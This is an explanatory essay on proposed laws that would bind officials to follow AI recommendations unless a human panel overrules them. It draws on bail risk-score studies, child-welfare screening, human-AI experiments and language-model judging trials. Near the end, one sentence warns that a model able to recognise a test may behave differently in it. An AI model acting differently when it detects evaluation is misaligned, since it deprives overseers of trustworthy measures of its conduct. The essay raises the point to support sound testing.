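# Requiring officials to follow AI recommendations unless a human panel overrules them

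## What the rule would require and who has proposed it

A deference rule is a law that requires a public official to follow an AI adviser's recommendation unless a panel of human experts overrules it. The adviser may be a modern AI system or an older statistical algorithm, such as the risk scores that public bodies have used for years. Courts use such tools to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, and child-protection agencies use them when they investigate reports of abuse. Officials are usually free to disagree with the recommendation, but a deference rule would give that freedom, in a narrower form, to the panel instead.

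The rule is meant for an AI that makes better decisions than officials on average, because part of that benefit is lost whenever officials wrongly reject its recommendations. The panel would be there to catch the AI's own mistakes, including systematic errors, which can repeat across thousands of cases because one system decides them all. As of December 2026, no statute, bill or scholarly proposal appears to state the whole rule, though several come close to parts of it.

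### The rule at a bail hearing

For example, a judge may have to decide whether a man arrested for burglary should await trial at home or in jail. Under a deference rule, the hearing might run as follows.

The court's staff send the adviser the charge, the man's criminal record, any court dates he has missed, his address and his work. The adviser returns an estimate, say a 15 per cent chance that he will commit an offence or fail to appear if the judge releases him. It also returns a recommendation, say release with weekly reporting to the police. To get from the estimate to the recommendation, someone has to choose the level of risk above which the state locks people up.

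Let p be the chance that the man offends or absconds if released, R the harm if he does, and D the harm of detaining him if he would have done neither. If detention entirely prevents the first kind of harm, it does less expected harm than release when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × D, or when p is greater than D / (D + R). A legislature that counts a needless detention as a quarter as bad as an offence on release has in effect set the threshold at 20 per cent, and the man goes home. If it counts a needless detention as only a tenth as bad, the threshold drops to about 9 per cent, and the man goes to jail on the same estimate. A law that binds the judge to the recommendation also binds the judge to this weighting, so the statute should state it openly.

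The judge must then sign the order that the adviser recommends. An override, meaning a departure by the individual official in charge of the case, would be unlawful. The judge can still check that the file describes the right man and contains nothing plainly false, and can explain the order to him. The drafters would have to decide whether the judge may also send the case to the panel, which would let the judge request a different order but not impose one. Without that option, a judge who notices an obvious mistake can only hope that one of the parties appeals.

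The defendant would have reason to appeal against detention and the prosecutor against release. But neither sees the many other cases, so the law would probably need to give someone else, such as an auditor, standing to bring a whole class of recommendations before the panel. The panel could confirm a recommendation, replace it, or send it back with corrected facts. A stronger panel could suspend the AI adviser for a category of defendants. The standard of review sets how wrong a recommendation must look before the panel may act, and can range from deciding the case afresh to intervening only for clear error.

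The law must also specify what happens while the panel deliberates. A man held for five days pending his appeal has spent those days in jail even if he wins. If he is released in the meantime, he may commit a burglary before the prosecutor wins an appeal to detain him.

Virginia has enacted the opposite rule for decisions on detention or release before trial. The Code of Virginia (2025) requires the judicial officer to make every such decision, prohibits making one without a human decision-maker, and leaves AI recommendations open to any challenge or objection the law permits.

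### Degrees of legal force

Advice can bind an official to different degrees, and much of the confusion about AI in government comes from failing to distinguish them. In the bail hearing, the degrees are as follows.

| Legal force | What the judge must do | Who may depart from the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Optional advice | Nothing; the judge need not even open it | The judge, silently |
| Duty to consult | Obtain the recommendation and read it | The judge, silently |
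| Follow-or-explain rule | Follow it or give written reasons | The judge, with the reasons on file |
| Presumption | Follow it unless the evidence passes a legal test | The judge, once the evidence passes that test |
| Deference rule | Follow it | Only the appeal panel |
| Full automation | Nothing; the system issues the order | Nobody, before the order takes effect |

The largest step is from a presumption to a deference rule. Even if a presumption is hard to rebut, the official who listened to the defendant can still act on what they heard. A deference rule gives that power to a panel that was not at the hearing. Full automation also removes the official, who is the last person who might notice, before the order takes effect, that the file belongs to someone else.

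*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports a coarser division by Sung Jun Han, who sorts AI governance by whether its authority is binding and whether the process behind it is democratic. Han finds the most pressing problems where authority is binding but the process is not democratic. A deference rule would be binding, but it is less clear whether the process would count as democratic, since an elected legislature would pass the law while no voter or representative would help make any particular recommendation.

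A system can also constrain officials more than its legal label suggests. Tech Policy Press' *When government algorithms quietly become rules* describes eCAT, software that American disability examiners use to write up their decisions. If the software has no place for a certain line of reasoning, that reasoning never enters the file that a court later reviews, and the court cannot tell that the omission came from the software rather than the examiner. Although no one has ordered the examiner to reach a particular decision, American courts judge whether an agency has made a binding rule by looking at whether its action constrains decisions in practice. An agency can constrain decisions merely by making a permissible result harder to reach.

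A deference rule might constrain outcomes less than a presumption in favor of the AI's recommendation that almost no evidence could rebut, if the appeal panel sat every day, heard anyone who asked and decided each case afresh. The type of rule determines who may depart from the recommendation, but how often departures happen will depend on how difficult it is to appeal.

### Repeated cases and one-off decisions

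Officials make thousands of decisions on bail and thousands on disability benefits, so an agency can compare an AI adviser's recommendations with the outcomes, correct the adviser and compare again. Each decision affects one person or household, and a panel can reverse many of the mistakes, though the reversal may come late.

By contrast, the decision to close a country's borders at the start of a pandemic may arise once in a generation, in conditions that no earlier case quite matches, so nobody can say how often the adviser has been right about it. There may also not be time for an appeal. If infections double every three days, the outbreak will be eight times as large by the time a panel has deliberated for nine days. Keeping the borders open until the panel finishes would in effect decide the appeal for those nine days.

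A record of accurate forecasts cannot settle how much hardship a country should accept to save a given number of lives. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI in the American administrative state, warns of "values laundering", in which an apparently neutral algorithm hides a choice between values. It concludes that in major policy questions AI should clarify which decisions officials are making but should not make them. Rost, writing about systems far more capable than today's, reaches a compatible limit for a different reason. Where people cannot follow an AI's reasoning, its authority may have to stay within areas where they can at least judge it by its results.

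Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, argued in a 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that some people already forecast social and political events better than others do. This skill is therefore real, and AI could have more of it. An AI adviser might build up a record on hundreds of small forecasts, such as next week's hospital admissions, before any government asked it about the border. That record would be useful evidence of how well it judges the facts, but much weaker evidence of how well it would judge a rare event unlike anything in the record. It would not settle how to weigh lives against hardship.

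Some policy decisions are made less often than bail decisions but more often than border closures. A central bank, for example, sets interest rates several times a year, so a record accumulates, but slowly, and the economy changes in the meantime. The case for binding advice is generally strongest for repeated decisions about individuals, and anyone who extends it to emergencies needs a further argument.

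### Proposals that come near the rule

Law professor Orly Lobel's *Automation Rights* (2024) found hundreds of bills, reports and executive orders that sought to prohibit or restrain uses of AI, and virtually none that would mandate automation where it had proved safer or more consistent. That pattern has not obviously changed since. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write...* (December 2026) reported that Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, planned a constitutional amendment to bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking.

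Lobel wants to reverse the trend, and her essay goes further towards compulsion than anything else in this area. She points out that lawmakers insist most firmly on a human in the loop where the stakes are highest, although she thinks the evidence for automation is already strong in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. She proposes "automation rights", meaning a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, wherever it outperforms people. She also argues that the law should prohibit human intervention in some circumstances.

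She asks policymakers to compare machines with humans on performance, scale and access, opacity, ease of tracing failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. Each comparison should use the actual human record, including its faults. She suspects that people avoid this comparison because they favour whatever is already in place and overrate their own performance.

Her best precedent comes from aviation, where the law does take control away from people. Airliners may fly as little as a thousand feet apart vertically if their instruments meet set standards of accuracy and the autopilot is in control, so pilots give up the controls where the margin is smallest. But everyone agrees on how high the aircraft should be, and an error shows up at once, neither of which is true of bail decisions.

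Lobel's evidence from public administration is more relevant but more limited. She cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools improved the work of child-welfare caseworkers and lowered the risk of invasive investigations. Those tools assisted caseworkers, so the study supports giving officials good advice but is little evidence of what would happen if they had to follow it. On criminal justice, Lobel holds that COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, and similar tools reduce racial bias overall, though she acknowledges a long dispute over whether COMPAS does so.

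Lobel's proposal is not quite a deference rule, because the duty falls mainly on whoever decides whether to deploy a system, such as an agency. The exception lies in the performance test, since no duty arises where the machine does worse, and she provides no appeal panel. Where she would forbid human intervention, the result is full automation. Where she would allow it, she leaves open how far an official must follow any particular recommendation. *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), an essay in The Regulatory Review, starts from the same premise but is more cautious. It argues that if machines turn out to work better in the respects that matter, there is at least a prima facie case against a right to a worse decision by a human. One could accept this and still think that officials should be free to disagree with the machine.

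An appeal route is central to *The agentic referee*, a proposal by the California judge Karin Schwartz (2026). In the civil department where she recently presided, the first free date for a motion was more than four months away. Many of those motions concern discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answers before trial, and a single motion can contain hundreds of small disputes. Schwartz suggests that the parties could agree to let a vetted AI system propose the ruling. The system would use only the record that the judge has. Both sides would receive its exact output, and either could object to any part of it. A judge would then decide the contested parts independently.

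California's court rules require judges who use AI-generated material to take "reasonable steps" to verify it. Schwartz concedes that much of her proposal's benefit would disappear if judges had to check each entire ruling before the parties saw it. She suggests that it may be enough to vet the system in advance and then show its work to the two opposing parties, who have strong incentives to find mistakes. On that reading, a ruling to which neither party objects could stand without any judge having worked through it, and in this one respect her proposal resembles a deference rule.

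In other respects, Schwartz's proposal falls well short of the rule. The judge owes the AI no deference, since any objection brings a fresh decision, and the procedure applies only to parties who have consented to it. Schwartz also excludes sanctions that end a case or settle an issue in it, and cases in which one side has no lawyer or is badly outmatched. The bail hearing would fail several of these conditions, because an arrested man and the state are seldom evenly matched, and his consent means little if he would otherwise wait in a cell for a human decision. Not everyone in her profession would go even as far as she does. Another author, writing as a judge in the Daily Journal, holds that under California law judging is for now "a job limited to humans", who must defend their reasoning in the open and whom higher courts can correct.

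In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) asks when a person should believe a reliable AI's output. One answer, which he calls AI Preemptionism, is that the output should entirely replace the user's own reasons. The argument for it is that if an adviser reliably outperforms you, mixing your own judgement into its answer risks making the answer worse. This is about the best argument there is for a deference rule, but Lange rejects it.

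He has three objections. A good track record can make a system seem infallible, and users will then assume that it has already considered whatever they know. AI systems also lack the hesitation and visible incoherence that help people notice when a human expert is going wrong, so people who rely on these systems may not notice when they become unreliable. Finally, many systems give a verdict without reasons, and a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for such a verdict has no basis for her belief.

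Lange would have the user treat the AI's output as a weighty reason among others. In practice the user defers by default to a system of proven reliability, and withholds deference on any of four grounds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

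The last ground is broad. Suppose the file lists the burglary suspect as homeless, but his sister offers him a room in court. On Lange's account, the judge may depart from a recommendation to detain him or ask the AI for an updated assessment, so in legal terms the recommendation would be a presumption. Under a deference rule, the judge could correct the file and ask again, but if the recommendation came back unchanged, the judge would have to sign it, and only the panel could overrule it.

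His view is perhaps closer to the one he rejects than he suggests. When none of the four grounds applies, the user defers, as a preemptionist would advise. He and the preemptionist disagree mostly about how easily the exceptions should apply.

Lange is writing about belief, whereas a legal duty concerns action. A judge can sign an order she thinks is mistaken, keep her reasons for disagreeing and, if the law allows, send them to the panel. His third objection is therefore somewhat weaker against a deference rule. His worry that experts who always defer will lose the skill to check still applies in full, because panel members have to learn that skill somewhere. He adds that few current systems would qualify for default deference, which requires sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing checks on reliability and some means for users to notice when an exception applies. Greater capability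 alone does not meet those conditions.

The most sweeping related proposal is *Superjustice* (Becher and Alarie, 2026), a book that Oxford University Press scheduled for July 2026. It responds to overloaded courts and unaffordable lawyers with a blueprint for "hybrid" justice, in which people and AI together would achieve what neither could alone. Law would adapt to individual circumstances, and communities would gain power through decentralised governance. The published outline covers legal education, professional roles and institutions, but does not require any official to obey an AI. Alarie, a tax scholar, is also chief executive of Blue J, which sells AI tools for tax research, so he has a commercial as well as an academic interest in the subject.

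### Public pressure in place of a duty

Shulman's account of AI advisers in the 80,000 Hours interview suggests that a legal duty may not be necessary. He imagines public, widely trusted advice from a system he nicknames "HonestGPT". A leader could legally ignore it, but everyone would know what the best estimate was, and the leader would look much worse to voters if things then went wrong. Leaders who followed the advice and had bad luck could deflect some of the blame by pointing to it.

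Shulman uses COVID-19 as an example. Local officials in Wuhan had reason to play down the first cases because bad news could hurt their careers. If they could have cited honest AI advice, they would have been better able to defend raising the alarm. The United States spent heavily on making vaccines before trials had finished, but in Shulman's view it should have spent at least ten times as much. Politicians feared the embarrassment of paying for a vaccine that failed more than they valued ending the pandemic sooner. Public AI advice would have changed this by making caution politically risky too. This kind of pressure also suits urgent decisions such as border closures better than a deference rule would, because no panel has to meet.

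The arrangement depends on people trusting the AI adviser, which Shulman acknowledges is difficult. If a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and the answer suits OpenAI, the government has reason to doubt it. His solution is for leaders to rely on systems that their own allies have built or at least audited. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that many people will distrust even an excellent record, and that politics is a contest for power as well as a search for answers. An opposition party, he said, might ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that voters would punish such tactics if they could see them, and that even 5 per cent of voters could have an enormous effect if they changed their votes based on honest assessments. He also allowed that people may use AI to reinforce the views they already hold. He expects AI to improve public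 knowledge on balance, but thinks the overall effect will be either much better or much worse than the present.

His mechanism works only if the public watches the official and can see the failure, as with a president in a pandemic. At a bail hearing, the public can see only one of the judge's two possible mistakes. If she releases a man whom the adviser wanted to detain, and he commits another burglary, the newspapers can report it, but if she detains a man whom the adviser wanted to release, no one ever learns that he would have come back for his trial. Making the advice public would put far more pressure on her to avoid the first mistake, so she would probably follow advice to detain more faithfully than advice to release. A deference rule, whatever its other faults, would hold her equally to both kinds of advice.

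## The comparison an AI adviser must win before its advice binds

A deference rule takes away the official's power to override the AI, so a legislature considering one needs to know whether overrides improve decisions or make them worse. That means comparing the AI alone with an official who has seen its recommendation. Lobel's duty to automate would arise wherever a machine outperforms people, which is the wrong comparison for a binding rule because the official already has the AI's recommendation. She usually follows it, perhaps partly because, as Albright argues in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for some decisions.

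The AI has to make better decisions than an official who sees its advice and may reject it. It could outperform every unaided official and still do worse than officials who use its advice, if they can tell which of its recommendations are wrong. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, makes the similar point that a tool may predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive its predictions as advice. The appeal panel would correct some of the AI's errors and add some of its own, but the first thing to measure is how much officials' overrides improve or worsen decisions.

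### When overrides help

Suppose a decision has only two results, such as release and detention. An override then either corrects an AI error or reverses a correct recommendation. Let B be the gain from correcting an error, C the loss from reversing a correct recommendation, and q the share of overrides that correct an error. The average net gain from an override is qB − (1 − q)C, which is positive only when q is greater than C / (B + C). If B and C are equal, more than half of all overrides must correct errors to produce a net gain.

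In an invented example, an AI adviser decides 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. Officials override it 1,200 times, correcting 300 errors but spoiling 900 right answers, so errors rise from 1,000 to 1,600. Only a quarter of the overrides are right, so they are worth having only if correcting an error does more than three times as much good as spoiling a right answer does harm.

These officials are not choosing blindly. They rejected 30 per cent of the wrong recommendations and only 10 per cent of the right ones. They still did harm, because right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones by nine to one. If e is the AI's error rate, h the share of wrong recommendations that officials override and f the share of right ones that they override, overrides help only when

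h / f > ((1 − e) / e) × (C / B).

Suppose that overriding a right recommendation does as much harm as overriding a wrong one prevents. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, officials must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one for their overrides to do more good than harm. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, they must be more than 49 times as likely. An official whose overrides improved on a mediocre AI's recommendations can therefore do harm when working with a more accurate one, even if the official is as skilled as before.

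The stakes also depend on the direction of the override. Suppose the legislature counts a needless detention as a quarter as bad as an offence on release, as in the bail hearing above. A judge who detains people against the adviser's recommendation does good on balance if more than 20 per cent of them would have offended. A judge who releases people against its recommendation does good on balance only if more than 80 per cent of them behave. A count that treats all errors as equal misses this difference. Overrides may pass the test in one direction and fail it in the other, in which case the law should bind officials in one direction only.

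### Bail judges and their algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made nearly this comparison with real bail decisions. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system used facts such as a defendant's age, criminal record and current charges to score the risks of missing court and of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. A score of 6 for a new arrest triggered a recommendation to detain, which the system made in about 16 per cent of cases. Judges could override the system for any reason, and did so in 12 per cent of cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

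A judge may override the algorithm because her values make her stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, the researchers held each judge's release rate fixed. If a judge released 80 per cent of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed had the algorithm released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest.

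The comparison is difficult because nobody learns how a man the judge jailed would have behaved if released. A researcher cannot assume that he would have behaved like released people with the same score, since the judge may have jailed him for a good reason that the score did not include. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Angelova and colleagues estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved by using the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time. Different judges therefore saw similar groups of people, and some judges released nearly all of them. The records of these lenient judges give a good idea of how people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to the point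 where a judge releases everyone. They repeated this for the defendants below each of a series of score cut-offs, which gave them the misconduct rate under the algorithm at every release rate they needed.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and they report the same figure in the version that the Review of Economic Studies later accepted. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though the margin of error on that figure is wide. Among the people whom judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if the court had released everyone, so the judges were apparently not even jailing the riskier people.

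The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, so luck does not explain the difference. The better judges were no more experienced than the rest and overrode the algorithm about as often. Of the personal characteristics checked, only a past career in law enforcement made a clear difference, and judges who had one were less likely to be in the better group.

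Both groups used the facts in the score similarly but differed in how they used facts the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted much misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose files noted aggravating factors, although those factors did predict misconduct. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

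Lange would let people depart from a reliable AI when they have reasons that it plausibly did not account for. In this court, most judges who relied on such reasons made their decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to rank individual judges reliably, which makes it hard to let only the best 10 per cent override. They suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the better judges use, which may be more practical.

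These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The study is therefore strong evidence against overrides by officials who have read only the file, but weaker evidence about a judge who has questioned the defendant and heard from his sister.

The study also leaves open how many people the court should release. People whom judges released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released on the algorithm's advice. The study's averages imply that roughly 29 per cent of them committed misconduct and about seven in ten did not. If a needless detention is a quarter as bad as misconduct on release, these overrides were not justified, because eight in ten would have had to avoid misconduct. The threshold falls to half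 if the two are equally bad, and the overrides easily meet it.

### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a much less favourable result for an algorithm. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, they tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score prominent in American courts. The judge had to decide whether to release a defendant on a promise to return or demand cash bail. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw the score and its recommendation.

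Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70 to about 76 per cent, but did not measurably improve decisions. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the score alone had determined the decisions. No cases in the trial were decided that way, so they calculated the best and worst results that the data allowed. Even with this uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. In cases where the judge did not see the score, the score recommended cash bail in 36 per cent and the judge imposed it in 25 per cent.

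The result might depend on how bad each kind of error is, so Ben-Michael and colleagues weighted one error from one hundredth to 100 times as heavily as the other. The score was not clearly better than the judge at any ratio in that range. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better once a needless demand for bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crime, the judge was clearly better once the ratio reached 0.35. Below those values, neither was clearly better. These figures come from interim data.

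The two studies differ in what they measure, as well as in their tools and courts. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, including the cut-off. A score can rank people better than a judge and still recommend bail for too many of them. A deference rule would bind the judge to both the ranking and the cut-off, so an adviser has to pass a test of both. If it fails only because of the cut-off, the legislature can change the cut-off and test again.

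A rule could also bind officials in only some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases in which a judge should follow the score. They found them only where the scores for missed court dates and new crime were fairly high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence, and the gain was tiny. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a more encouraging result by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who used bail data from an earlier study. Replacing judges with an algorithm clearly helped in the kinds of cases where they made systematic mistakes. When the algorithm replaced them in all cases, whether it did better depended on how one weighed jail against crime.

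### Hotline staff and the wrong scores

The case for overrides is stronger when the AI itself has gone wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county investigates. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county would later remove a child from home or that someone would report the family again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. This resembles a deference rule that binds staff only when the score favours investigating, with a supervisor in place of the panel.

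For part of the time the tool was in use, a fault in its database queries returned zeros in place of other values, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. Their suspicions were often right, as the county opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families they investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

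Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all families with a mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. The study cannot show whether staff would beat a properly working tool, because it treats the score the tool should have displayed as the correct one. It does show that people can catch a systematic error without being told about it.

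De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff managed this because they heard the call themselves and could still open the county's records, where the correct information remained. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. Recruits who have never worked without a score may not do as well, and under a deference rule they would eventually make up the whole office. In a later version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova add that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the staff's decisions than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

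If a deference rule had covered low scores as well as high ones, officials would not have investigated the case of a child whose score was wrongly low, and the family would have had no reason to appeal. The rule could avoid some of this harm by letting officials correct the facts and run the adviser again, but this helps only if they can see the data the adviser used. The tool in Allegheny County displayed only a score, so staff could not see that it had counted zero earlier reports for a family with several.

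### Experiments on people working with AI

Laboratory studies cover many more tasks, though seldom with officials as subjects. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so most of the human subjects were in a position like that of an official who may override the AI.

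Whether the human or the AI was better alone matters more than the average. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Where the human was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. One set of experiments in the review found this pattern using the same design for two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and people with the AI 69 per cent. On identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Compared with the combination, a rule that bound people to the AI would have raised accuracy by four points on the hotel reviews and lowered it by 17 on the birds.

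Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. If so, Lobel's simpler test, whether the machine outperforms people, is a fair first guide to whether overrides will do harm, but only a guide, because results varied greatly between experiments. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, so an agency cannot count on these features to make overrides worthwhile.

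These averages come mostly from older kinds of AI, and they may not be stable. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in an almost entirely new set of experiments, all with generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers' own checks were small.

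The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this was only a correlation. In bail decisions, the judge might establish the facts and the AI adviser might use them to estimate the risk. A deference rule could accommodate this division if the judge's part comes before the recommendation.

### Language models as judges

Risk scores forecast behaviour, whereas a language model can also apply law to facts. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o decided a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was a general whose army had supported another force that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was specifically directed at the crimes. The precedent supplied with the case required such proof in some versions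 but not in others. The defendant was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation in some versions, and was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal in others.

The sympathetic defendant's remorse had no bearing on the legal question, but the judges were more likely to rule for him, and they gave the precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as law students had done. Other language models largely did the same. In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), the newer GPT-5 decided which state's law governed a car accident, a problem 61 federal judges had already faced. It gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so significantly less often.

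Both experiments compare the AI with judges who had no AI, so they do not measure overrides directly. The second still implies that if the adviser makes no errors, every override is a mistake, however wise the judge. That holds only where the law supplies a right answer, as it did by design in both experiments. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that following the rules so closely makes GPT-4o the better judge, since judges who soften a rule for a remorseful defendant may be doing part of their job. A legislature has to decide whether such leniency is part of the job before anyone can count errors, because that determines whether an override made for this reason is a correction or a mistake.

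Results with language models also become outdated quickly. The Dane County researchers gave Llama 3, an open model that is now far behind the best, the same facts as the risk score. Like the score, it called for unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran cite a 2024 study in which language models invented or misstated things in 58 to 88 per cent of legal queries. Neither result describes a current model, but an agency should measure the same kinds of error in the model it plans to use.

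An adviser should answer accurately and also decline to answer when it lacks the facts. Guessing is more dangerous under a deference rule than under ordinary advice, because an official who spots a guess is not allowed to disregard it on her own. The law could require the adviser to return such cases to the official undecided, and the test could penalise a confident wrong answer more heavily than a refusal to answer. The test should also use live cases where possible, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. An agency could run the adviser silently alongside its officials for some months before the advice becomes binding.

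### What must be tested again

A new model makes different errors, even if it makes fewer. Suppose the adviser in the invented example now gets only 200 of 10,000 cases wrong. If officials still override 30 per cent of its wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of its right ones, they correct 60 errors and add 980, which leaves 1,120. Overrides now add a net 920 errors, up from 600. But the override rates could change, because officials might trust the new model more or find its remaining errors easier to see. An agency that replaces the model therefore has to measure the overrides again as well as the model's accuracy.

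When the population changes, a score can keep ranking people correctly and still give the wrong recommendations. Suppose a city starts sending text-message reminders of court dates and everyone's risk falls by half. The riskiest defendants are still the riskiest, but the adviser reports 20 per cent for people whose true risk is now 10 per cent, and a court that detains at 20 per cent will jail them. An agency can detect this only by checking calibration, which means checking whether about 20 per cent of people scored at 20 per cent go on to offend or abscond. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of risk scores report calibration. They also conclude that the evidence is too weak to predict how a given tool will perform outside the place where it was studied.

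A change in the law can alter what counts as an error. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, which is also what the algorithm predicted. If the legislature told judges to also consider the effect of detention on a defendant's children, the algorithm's forecasts would be as accurate as before, but its recommendations would leave out a factor the law required. A language model may adapt more easily, since GPT-4o followed whichever precedent the file contained. That is a reason to expect it to pass a new test, but the test would still be necessary.

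A deference rule also makes it harder to test the adviser again. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved only because some judges released people whom others would have jailed. That variation disappears once every judge has to follow the same recommendation. The agency would still collect evidence about recommendations to release, but its only evidence about recommendations to detain would come from the defendants released after successful appeals.

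One remedy is to leave a random share of cases, perhaps one in twenty, to officials who see the advice but can override it. The agency could then keep comparing these officials with those bound by the advice, and some officials would keep practising the judgement that an appeal panel will need. However, two defendants with identical files might face different rules because of a lottery, and the law would have to authorise this openly.

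## Existing rules that press officials to follow an algorithm

Some legal systems let officials depart from a recommendation but discourage them from doing so. An official who departs from one may have to write an explanation, persuade a superior or take more of the blame if the decision turns out badly. Officials in Kentucky's bail courts, China's criminal courts and the US federal sentencing system have all worked under this kind of pressure.

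### A recommendation as a costly default

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this pressure mathematically. An official chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as jailing a defendant or releasing him. She and the algorithm each have some information that the other lacks. In most models of advice, a recommendation matters only because of the information it gives her. McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal penalty, which she suffers if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The penalty might be an audit, public criticism, or regret at having passed up a better option.

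In the bail hearing, the threshold for detention was D / (D + R), or 20 per cent if D, the harm of a needless detention, is a quarter of R, the harm of an offence on release. Let K be the extra penalty the judge herself bears if she releases a man against advice and he offends. When the adviser recommends detention, she now detains whenever the risk is above D / (D + R + K). If K is as large as R, her threshold falls to about 11 per cent. Suppose she has taken everything the adviser knows into account and puts a man's risk at 15 per cent. She would release him if there were no recommendation, but she detains him if the adviser recommends it, even though her estimate of his risk is the same.

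As K grows, the official departs from the recommendation only when she is sure she is right. Her decisions get worse because she stops acting on what only she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings an official would make better decisions with no recommendation.

Their proof assumes that the official reads her own information correctly and otherwise wants what the legislature wants. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied misread their own information, so pressure to follow the algorithm might have improved their decisions. The model explains how pressure works, but whether the pressure helps depends on how good the overrides it prevents would have been.

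McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm either give the more intimidating recommendation less often or make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The second option leaves the official free to use her own judgement where it is most valuable.

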